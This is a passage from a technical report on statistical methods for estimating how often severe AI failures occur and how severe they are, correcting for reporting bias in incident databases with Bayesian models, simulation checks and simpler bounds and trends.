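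Splicing is probably the most realistic choice, but it requires knowing where the body ends and the tail begins. Gibbon and Mortlock had a similar problem with star counts in *Bayesian Inference of the Tip of the Red Giant Branch* (2026). Their model joins two power laws at the brightness where red giant stars run out. In simulations, they could locate the join reliably only if the density of stars just above it was less than about half the density just below. With a smaller drop, the posterior could have several separate peaks, even with thousands of stars in the simulated catalogues. A spliced severity distribution usually has no drop at the join, only a change of slope, so a few hundred AI incidents are unlikely to locate it. A Pareto distribution above a fairly high minimum is a better starting point, with a lognormal as the alternative.

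A Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is useless to an insurer. Albrecher and Beirlant show, for example, large marine liability claims with an estimated index between about 0.9 and 1.25. One remedy they describe is to cut the distribution off at the largest possible loss, such as a policy limit. If the index is 1 and the minimum loss is $10,000, the average loss is about $115,000 with a cap of $1 billion and $161,000 with a cap of $100 billion.

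### Setting the priors

The analyst can base a prior for the tail index on losses in other industries. The index was about 1.5 in the Boston Fed's study of bank losses, close to the value for the marine claims. A prior centred on 1.2, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 2.4, would cover both. We don't know whether AI losses resemble either, so the analyst should also try a wider prior.

The prior on the detection curve comes from audits, surveys or experts, and it often matters more than all the others.

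A prior proportional to 1/N on the number of failures, N, is convenient but has no upper limit, so the fit can pair a tiny α with an enormous N. *Precision Requirements for Monte Carlo Sums within Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (Essick and Farr, 2022) suggests a prior that falls off above a chosen scale *r*. After averaging over N, this amounts to replacing α with α + 1/*r* in the likelihood. If *r* is 10 million failures, all values of α far below one in 10 million have nearly the same likelihood, so the fit can't keep pushing α towards zero.

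Before fitting the model, the analyst should draw several sets of parameter values from the priors and simulate an incident database from each set. If many of these databases have either no entries or 10 million, the priors are too vague.

### Letting harm types differ

To share information between types of harm, the analyst can assume that their tail indices follow a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, τ, measures how much the types differ. Suppose the curve has a centre of 1.2 and a τ of 0.2, and two types of harm each have an index of 1.6 when the analyst fits them separately.

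| Entries | Index from these entries alone | Standard error | Estimate after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.31 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.54 |

The estimate for the type with 25 entries moves most of the way to the common centre, while the estimate for the type with 400 hardly moves. In a real fit, she would also estimate the centre and τ.

Gibbon and Mortlock used this approach to combine 11 fields of stars in one galaxy. The fields differed by more than measurement noise could explain, with a τ of about 0.07 magnitudes (a logarithmic unit of brightness). Treating the fields as identical would have made the combined result look too precise.

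Detection probably differs between harm types too. But entries alone can't show whether a difference between types comes from severity or from detection, and the bank study found the same problem with lines of business. She should let both vary by harm type only if she has audits for more than one type.

### Computing the detected fraction

If detection depends only on severity, the analyst can calculate α by ordinary numerical integration, with no random error. Simulation is easier once the model includes language, country, harm type and rating errors. Farr (2019), in *Accuracy Requirements for Empirically-Measured Selection Functions*, gives the standard recipe. She draws M failures from a convenient reference distribution, finds which of them enter the simulated database, and calculates

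α ≈ (1/M) × sum over recorded failures of p(s | λ) / p_ref(s)

The ratio weights each simulated failure, giving more weight to severities that are more common in the candidate population than in the reference distribution. With this weighting, the same simulated failures can be used for every candidate.

The simulated failures pass only through the detection curve that the analyst assumed, whereas gravitational-wave astronomers use simulated signals to test a real search program. Simulating more failures makes the arithmetic more precise but doesn't make the curve more accurate.

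The reference distribution needs enough extreme failures. If it is a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the estimate of α has infinite variance for any population with an index of 1 or less, because a few huge failures get very large weights. Using a reference distribution with an index near the bottom of the plausible range avoids this.

### How many simulated failures are enough

Small errors in α matter because the likelihood contains α to the power −*n*. With 100 entries, a 1% error in α changes the likelihood by a factor of 2.7, and a 5% error changes it by a factor of about 130. The sampler may then draw one population more often only because the simulation underestimated its α by chance. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (Heinzel and Vitale, 2025) shows that noise in α makes the likelihood too large on average, especially where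 the noise is greatest. The paper provides a correction term that removes most of this bias.

The published precision rules use the *effective number* of simulated detections, which is α squared divided by the variance of the estimate of α. If α is 1% and the reference distribution matches the candidate population, a million simulated failures give an effective number of about 10,000.

Farr showed that the effective number must exceed four times the number of entries. Otherwise, the posterior for the number of failures has no proper peak once the analyst allows for the uncertainty in α. Heinzel and Vitale found that this rule is necessary but not sufficient. The noise in α adds *n*² divided by the effective number to the variance of the log-likelihood. They proved that keeping the total variance below 1 limits the error in the posterior.

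| Entries | Effective number under Farr's rule | Effective number for a variance below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 625 |
| 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |

The threshold of 1 comes from Talbot and Golomb's *Growing Pains* (2023). They added random errors to a known posterior in 4,800 trials and found clear bias once the typical variance of log-likelihood differences exceeded about 1. In *GWTC-4.0* (2025), the gravitational-wave collaborations similarly discarded every posterior sample with a log-likelihood variance above 1.

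This limit can be stricter than necessary. Essick and Farr note that only differences between plausible populations matter, and that errors partly cancel when the same simulated events are used for similar populations. In good cases, the number of simulations needs to grow only in proportion to the number of entries, not its square. In one of Heinzel and Vitale's examples, a simple model with 1,000 events gave stable results even with a variance of about 10. A more flexible model easily satisfied Farr's rule, with an effective number of at least 100,000, but repeated runs disagreed and some excluded the truth. Noise in the calculations for individual events contributed to this failure. Heinzel and Vitale recommend calculating how much information the approximation loses and keeping the loss below about 0.2 bits, and they have released software that does this.

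An AI analyst can usually follow the strict rule, because simulating a failure takes only a few random numbers. With 400 entries and an α of 1%, she would need about 16 million simulated failures. She would need fewer if she added up the failures' detection probabilities instead of deciding at random whether each one enters the database. For the mild, moderate and severe failures in this report's first table, she would need about 6.5 million.

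She should also check how quickly the noise in α shrinks as the simulation grows. *Observational selection effects on radio pulsars are minimal for masses* (2026) did this by simulating 10 million pulsar systems and recalculating α from subsets of them. The error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of systems, reaching about 0.69% for the full set. An error of that size would change the log-likelihood by 0.69 with 100 entries but by 6.9 with 1,000, so she may need a larger simulation as the database grows.

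### Testing the code on simulated databases

A mistake in the likelihood is hard to spot in real results because nobody knows the true values. Analysts can check for one by simulating databases from known populations, fitting the model to each database as if the data were real, and comparing the estimates with the true values.

Mandel and colleagues did this for merging neutron stars. They estimated one parameter, λ, that sets how unequal the masses in a pair tend to be. They drew 100 values of λ from the prior, simulated a catalogue for each and calculated the posterior from each catalogue. If the method is correct, the true value should lie below the posterior's 30th percentile in 30% of the catalogues, below its 80th percentile in 80%, and so on. A graph of these percentages, called a *probability–probability plot*, should then follow the diagonal, and theirs did, within random variation.

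They then repeated the test with a wrong formula that included the extra detection factor and omitted α. With 10 events per catalogue, the curve was already off the diagonal, but the bias was smaller than the typical random error. With 100 events, the bias was a few times larger than the random error. Because only the random error shrinks as a catalogue grows, a bias of 0.7 standard errors at 10 events becomes 2.2 at 100. An AI analyst should test her code on simulated databases at least as large as the real one, because she could miss the mistake in smaller ones.

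The shape of the plot helps diagnose the fault. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a biased method gives a curve that lies entirely above or below the diagonal. An overconfident method gives an S-shaped curve that starts above the diagonal, crosses it in the middle and ends below it.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the code is exactly right. With 100 simulated databases, the share below the 30th percentile will often vary between 25% and 35% by chance. Reusing simulated events weakens the test further. *Flexible Proposal Distributions for Gravitational-Wave Population Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) tested 160 catalogues of 69 events, but drew them from only 20 populations, so some catalogues shared events. The paper therefore warns that its result doesn't show that every parameter is exactly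 calibrated.

Drawing the true values from the prior can also be impractical. Gibbon and Mortlock's wide priors sometimes produced catalogues with too few stars to analyse or far too many for the software, so they instead simulated 300 catalogues from one realistic set of true values. On average, their estimates were within 0.13 posterior standard deviations of the truth. This shows that the method works for that population, but it may not work for others. An analyst of AI incidents could simulate several cases, including a heavy tail with the same chance of detection at every severity and a lighter tail with a chance of detection that rises with severity. These two cases can produce identical entries.

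If she simulates and fits with the same detection curve, she tests only the code. She should also simulate with one curve and fit with another, to learn how much a wrong curve would matter. In 200 simulations, Gibbon and Mortlock fitted a sharp threshold to catalogues in which noise had blurred the threshold. The estimated slope of the main power law was too steep by 1.9 posterior standard deviations on average. The wrong curve also shifted the estimated join by about half a standard deviation, even though the join was far above the threshold.

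### What more entries buy

With *n* usable entries, the relative error of an estimated tail index is about 1/√n. The last column below shows how an error of that size changes the estimated share of failures above 1,000 times the minimum severity, when the true index is 1 and the true share is 0.1%.

| Usable entries | Relative error of the index | Estimated share of extreme failures |
|---|---|---|
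| 25 | 20% | 0.025% to 0.40% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05% to 0.20% |
| 400 | 5% | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

An entry is usable only if its severity is above the minimum and it is independent of the others. MIT's tracker has at most 332 incidents above the lowest grade for direct financial harm. If those came in clusters of four, they would count as about 83 independent entries, and the error would be 11%.

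Mandel and colleagues needed far more data for neutron stars, about 1,000 detections, to measure λ to within 0.01. That precision is roughly enough to distinguish a population with a typical mass ratio of 0.71 from one with 0.62. They needed so many detections because the measurements were noisy and each one added little information. An AI analyst would likewise need more entries if the severity ratings were poor.

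The table also makes the unrealistic assumption that she knows the detection curve. Suppose the recorded index is 1 and the probability of detection is proportional to severity raised to the power γ, so that the true index is 1 + γ. If she estimates γ from an audit as 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25, her estimate of the true index is 1.5. Its standard error is 0.32 with 25 entries and 0.25 with 400, so sixteen times as many entries reduce the error by only about a fifth. With 400 entries, a better audit that halved the error in γ would reduce the standard error to about 0.13. After the first hundred or so entries, she should probably spend her time on audits rather than on collecting more incidents.

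### Checks on the real database

*Raising the minimum severity* should leave the estimated index about the same if the model is right. Suppose the index is 1, with 400 entries above $10,000 and 100 above $40,000. Dropping the losses below $40,000 will then typically change the estimate by about 0.09. A jump from 1.0 to 1.3 would suggest that the detection curve or the severity family is wrong for small losses. Gibbon and Mortlock raised their brightness threshold step by step and set it in the middle of the range where the answer was stable.

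She can also leave out one database and refit the model, using a detection curve for the others. If the estimate is 100 severe failures a year with all three databases but 300 without the OECD's monitor, at least one curve is wrong, or the monitor's duplicates are distorting the fit. Similar estimates are only weak evidence that the model is right, because the databases rely on similar news sources.

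To test the model on *held-out records*, the analyst fits it to four fifths of the entries and predicts the rest. If it predicts that 10 of 100 held-out entries will exceed $1 million and 25 do, the fitted tail is probably too light for the recorded losses, because chance would typically produce a difference of about three. If she holds out the most recent year instead, she can test whether the model still works as press attention and editors' habits change.

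*Replacing the severity family* often has the largest effect. Clauset and colleagues recommend first testing whether a Pareto distribution is plausible, rejecting it if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and then comparing its likelihood with that of rivals such as the lognormal. They note, in a passage quoted in *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014), that data compatible with a power law are often compatible with a lognormal too. Hadley and colleagues warn that a bank's estimated capital needs can jump from year to year because the selected family changes. If two families fit about equally well but give very different shares of severe failures, the analyst should report both results.

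Finally, she should *compare each prior with its posterior*. If the two are the same for γ, the data provided no information about it. If the posterior is narrower, the information may still have come from the prior on another parameter. Suppose the entries show only that the true index minus γ is 0.8. If her prior limits the true index to between 1 and 2, that limit alone keeps γ from being below 0.2. Refitting with a wider prior on the index would reveal this.

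### Why a good fit does not confirm the detection curve

A model can pass most of these checks and still have the wrong detection curve, because the entries depend on the severity distribution and the curve together. Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) warn in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* that standard checks of a model's predictions cannot reveal selection bias.

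Statisticians have a precise version of this result for surveys with missing answers. People with high incomes may be less likely to state their income, for example. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) describes a proof that every model in which the missing answers affect who responds has a counterpart in which only the observed answers do. The two models fit the observed data equally well but can predict different missing answers. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2026) offers a formal way to choose between such models, but cautions that the chosen model may fit the observed data best without being the true explanation. Incident databases are a harder case because researchers don't know how many incidents went unreported, whereas survey researchers know how many people didn't answer.

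To test the detection curve, the analyst needs failures that she found without using the database. She can leave some of the failures found by audit out of the fit, then use the model to predict how many of them the database contains. If the model predicts 10 of 40 and she finds only two in the database, the curve is probably too high for failures of that kind, even if the model fits every recorded severity well.

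## Simpler estimates for when the assumptions fail

An analyst who can't test her detection curve against failures found elsewhere shouldn't report a full severity distribution. Most analysts can't run this test today, because nobody seems to have published a suitable audit. They can still answer narrower questions that need fewer assumptions.

### The case against a full estimate

Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database is not representative of the incidents that happen. Besides having the press biases described earlier, it tends to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated. They add that incident data typically reflect how people report more than how often things go wrong.

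Regulators of other products share this doubt. Manufacturers have a legal duty to report problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while no such duty applies to public AI databases. Even so, the FDA warns on its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page that nobody can judge how severe or frequent problems are from the number of reports alone.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges reporting bias but still describes incident databases as an important starting point for estimating how often harm occurs.

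These positions are compatible, because the FDA's warning is about reports used alone, and the full method adds outside evidence on detection. Without that evidence, the doubters are right that the full severity distribution can't be estimated, but some simpler estimates are still possible.

### A lower bound

If a database correctly records 64 severe failures, at least 64 happened, whatever the detection curve looks like. Mengesha and colleagues call recorded harm a "hard lower bound" for this reason. This minimum partly answers the regulator's question, and it may be enough if 64 severe failures would already justify a new rule. It doesn't help the insurer, because the share of failures that are severe also depends on the unknown total number of failures.

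The lower bound holds only if the entries behind it are correct. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* cautions that databases may record related events separately, so its 1,331 incidents may not all be distinct failures. Entries can also be wrongly attributed to AI. Agarwal and Nene concede that three of the incidents they cite may not be AI incidents under some definitions. Severity ratings can be wrong too. In the earlier example of a complete log, a reviewer labelled about 30 failures severe when only 10 were, so a "lower bound" of 30 would have been false. Severe entries are usually few enough for an analyst to reread them all and report one bound that includes disputed cases and another that excludes them.

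She should also count only harms that someone has identified individually. Mengesha and colleagues' language model found six entries on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in 2024 and estimated that they covered 15 to 71 arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union lists two documented cases for that year. The model's figure of 15 is an estimate, so she should not treat it as a lower bound.

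Sources outside the incident databases may provide a better bound. For investment scams that used deepfakes in 2025, the same search found 21 entries covering from 23 to 970,166 victims. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI that year, with losses of $632 million. Some complainants may have been wrong about the AI, but most would have to be wrong for the true number of victims to be as low as 23.

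A lower bound can also narrow another estimate. Suppose proxy data suggest 100 severe failures, with a 95% range from 50 to 200. If the database holds 64 confirmed severe failures, the analyst can rule out any total below 64, which removes about 10% of the probability and raises the median to about 105. For mishandled chatbot conversations about self-harm, the lower bound of about 10,000 is too far below an estimate of 4 million to change it.

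### The tail alone

If the detection curve is flat above some severity, an analyst can ignore failures below that threshold and fit a Pareto distribution to the rest. She needs outside evidence that the curve is flat there. To estimate the number of large failures, she also needs outside evidence of the curve's height. Without it, the entries above the threshold still give a lower bound on that number. An insurer whose policies pay only for large losses can use the shape of the fitted distribution alone.

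The drawback is a much smaller sample. Suppose a database has 400 independent losses above $10,000, with a recorded index of 1. The last column shows how an estimate whose true value is 1% changes when the index is off by one standard error.

| Threshold | Entries left | Relative error of the index | Estimated share above 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 400 | 5% | 0.8% to 1.3% |
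| $100,000 | 40 | 16% | 0.5% to 2.1% |
| $1 million | 4 | 50% | 0.1% to 10% |

A flat curve is most believable above $1 million, but almost no data remain there. Pooling several years would help, but only if the tail stayed the same over that time. Trout and colleagues think it may be getting heavier. They point out that the notable case of 2022 was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, whereas by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

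A few famous cases are weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the worst case also gets worse when there are more failures. With a tail index of 1, the worst of 1,000 failures is typically about ten times as severe as the worst of 100. Fitting the tail separately for each year would be a better test, if each year had enough entries.

### A range across detection curves

When several detection curves are plausible, the analyst can fit the model under each and report all the estimates. This assumes only that the true curve lies among those she tried. The table shows the estimates from three curves for the first invented database in this report, which had nine mild, 27 moderate and 64 severe entries.

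| Assumption | Detection probability (mild, moderate, severe) | Severe failures | Severe share | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The press strongly prefers severe failures | 0.1%, 3%, 64% | 100 | 1% | 9,900 |
| The preference is weaker | 1%, 10%, 64% | 100 | 8% | 1,170 |
| Companies also hide many severe failures | 0.1%, 3%, 20% | 320 | 3% | 10,120 |

She would report a severe share between 1% and 8%, and between 100 and 320 severe failures. Random error widens both ranges, so she should take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit from the three fits.

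Averaging the three shares would give a single figure, 4%, but that figure depends on which curves she happened to list. If she added two more curves almost identical to the one in the top row, the average would fall to 2.8% even though she had learned nothing new. An average makes sense only if she can defend a probability for each curve.

She can also use the range to decide what to investigate. Uncertainty about mild and moderate failures causes most of the spread in the severe share, so an insurer should pay for an audit of mild and moderate failures. A regulator who wants the number of severe failures should find out how many severe failures companies hide.

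Trout and colleagues report a similar kind of range. They combined four measures of incidents involving frontier or generative AI with five measures of use, and found that incidents per use in 2025 were about 20% of their 2023 level. Leaving out one measure at a time gave results from 11% to 31%. The decline therefore doesn't depend on any single measure, but the range doesn't account for a bias shared by all the incident measures. To account for that, they would also have to vary the assumed chance of detection.

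### Trends in harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking whether harm per use is rising or falling, because a trend can be right even when the totals are wrong. Suppose a database records a share d₁ of all harms in one year and d₂ in the next. Then

recorded harm₂ / recorded harm₁ = (d₂ / d₁) × (true harm₂ / true harm₁)

If the database records the same share of harms in both years, whether 1% or 0.01%, d₂/d₁ is 1 and the bias cancels. But if the share falls from 1% to 0.5%, recorded harm halves even if true harm stays the same. Dividing the growth in recorded harm by the growth in use gives a trend in harm per use. If the usage figures are off by the same factor in both years, that error cancels too.

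In Mengesha and colleagues' main example, US users had an estimated 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots mishandled about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and use by a factor of 3, so harm per use fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division, but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.) They label this combination "mitigating", meaning more use but less harm per use, even though total harm rose.

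Some large uncertainties do cancel out in the trend. The estimates use OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, all four totals would double but the trend wouldn't change.

Other errors remain. The fall in harm per use comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures on poor responses, which imply that the rate of poor responses fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025. If OpenAI changed how it judged responses, that change would look like an improvement in safety. Mengesha and colleagues also applied these figures to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%, so if the other chatbots respond worse, the estimate is further off for 2025 than for 2024.

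Their simulation of the uncertainty gives weights of 59% to the "mitigating" label, 10% to "escalating" and 32% to no classification. It draws the errors in the four totals independently, but the two years share some of their errors, so it may overstate the uncertainty about the trend.

Inferring a trend from incident counts is riskier because a falling chance of detection could explain the whole decline that Trout and colleagues found. The FDA rules out using device reports alone to evaluate changes in rates.

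The bias can change even if the detection curve stays constant. In the invented database, suppose that 100 of the 9,000 mild failures had been severe instead. There would still be 10,000 failures, but the database would hold 164 entries instead of 100. An analyst would see a 64% increase in failures when only their severity had changed. Calculating a separate trend for each severity grade avoids this mistake.

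A regulator can use a trend to judge whether safeguards are keeping up with use, and an insurer can use it to adjust last year's price. Neither can work out the number of severe failures or their share from the trend.

### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. In tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, as in the chatbot example. In tier 3, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The trend takes the confidence level of the weaker of its two estimates, harm or use.

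They abstained from estimating in several of their own cases. For wrongful arrests, the available numbers ranged from a few documented cases a year to about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by federal agencies. For cyberattacks that used AI, Verizon's count of breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40%. They attribute the fall to noise and to changes in who contributes data to Verizon. The changes in contributors create a bias that doesn't cancel out.

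The factor of 100 is a convention, and a wider range can still be useful. If experts put the number of severe failures between 100 and 50,000, a regulator who would act on 50 knows enough to act, because even the lower bound exceeds her threshold. An analyst who declines to give a best estimate should therefore still publish her lower bound.

### Severity from scenarios

Insurers can't wait for a history of claims, so some recent papers build the severity distribution from scenarios. This avoids the detection problem, because a researcher sees every failure in her own simulation, but she has to show that the simulated failures and their costs are realistic.

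*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) assigns a lognormal distribution of losses to each of four kinds of work done by AI agents. The average loss from a failure is about $501,000 in financial work, $24,300 in coding, $13,400 in web and support work, and $4,100 in document work. To check the scale of these figures, the paper compares them with 31 public events with known costs, from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payments firm. Most of these events did not involve AI agents. They also became public for the same reasons that severe failures reach incident databases, so the comparison has its own selection bias.

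Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting risk labels and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this confirms the validity of the labels "but not magnitude". They offer evidence for comparing insurance policies, not final prices. Nobody has tested the dollar amounts against real claims.

The upper tail looks especially doubtful. One of the 31 events is Knight Capital's loss of $460 million in 2012 from a faulty trading program, which Xu and colleagues use as an upper anchor for financial work. Under their lognormal settings, only about one financial failure in 17 million would cost that much. Either such losses are extraordinarily rare or the distribution underestimates their probability.

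*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies that buy insurance against AI losses. It multiplies the loss from a simulated task by 3.35 to get the company's loss, and by a further 12 if the failure is catastrophic. The sensitivity tests vary the 3.35 by about 10% but keep the 12 fixed, even though it matters most for the worst losses.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) starts from a similar process without AI, such as conventional warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail until there are enough AI data to refit the model. Few experts could reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, but the choice can greatly change the estimate. If ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average and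 extreme ones $1 million, the overall average is about $11,000 when ε is 0.1% and about $20,000 when it is 1%.

Trout and colleagues would rely more on tests of the actual system. They suggest using simulated deployments to estimate how often it fails, and incident data and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail, to estimate how severe the failures are. Unlike an industry average, this approach can distinguish a well-protected agent from a poorly protected one. But testers find only the failures they think of, and they still have to estimate how much each would cost.

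An insurer can use scenarios to answer its question for a specified system if the assumed costs and failure rates are right, but scenarios don't show how severe real AI failures have been.

### Does AI change too fast for past failures to matter?

Trout and colleagues object that loss models based on past data will always lag behind AI. They write that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear about as quickly. By the time an analyst has corrected the data for 2025, companies will have replaced most of the systems that failed.

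This is a strong objection to using the 2025 severity distribution to forecast 2027, but it doesn't apply to using the distribution to describe 2025. New models can't change how many of that year's failures were severe. A regulator who wants to know whether a rule worked needs to describe severity in the years before and after the rule took effect.

A forecast needs additional assumptions about how much people will use AI, how often it will fail per use, and how severe the failures will be. Suppose 100 severe failures happened in 2025. If use triples and failures per use fall to 0.56 of their earlier level, as in the chatbot example, the forecast is about 170. If failures per use don't fall, it is 300. If failures per use do fall but each failure becomes twice as likely to be severe, it is about 330.

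The forecast would also need to allow for kinds of failure that haven't happened yet, and for many failures at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defective update could harm thousands of customers at the same time. A forecast fitted to independent failures would not account for this risk.

Tests of current systems can supply some of these assumptions, but we still need past data to check the tests. If simulated deployments of 2025 systems predict 1,000 severe failures and a corrected estimate for 2025 gives 100, the simulations probably overestimate the number for 2027 as well.

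### Matching the estimate to the evidence

Each row gives the most ambitious estimate that the evidence supports on its own.

| Available evidence | Most ambitious estimate |
|---|---|
| Unchecked database entries | A description of what the database contains |
| Entries checked for duplicates, AI involvement and severity | A lower bound on the number of failures |
| Checked entries, and an outside reason to think detection is flat above some severity | The shape of the tail above that severity, if enough entries remain |
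| The same, plus the height of the detection curve | The number of failures above that severity |
| Checked entries and several plausible detection curves | A range for the severity distribution and the number of failures |
| Checked entries and audits covering all severities and the main kinds of failure | A full severity distribution and the number of failures, for a past period |
| Measures of harm and use in two periods, with a stable bias | The trend in harm per use |
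| Tests of one system and assumed costs | A conditional estimate of that system's losses |
| Only expert opinion, with a range wider than a factor of 100 | No best estimate |
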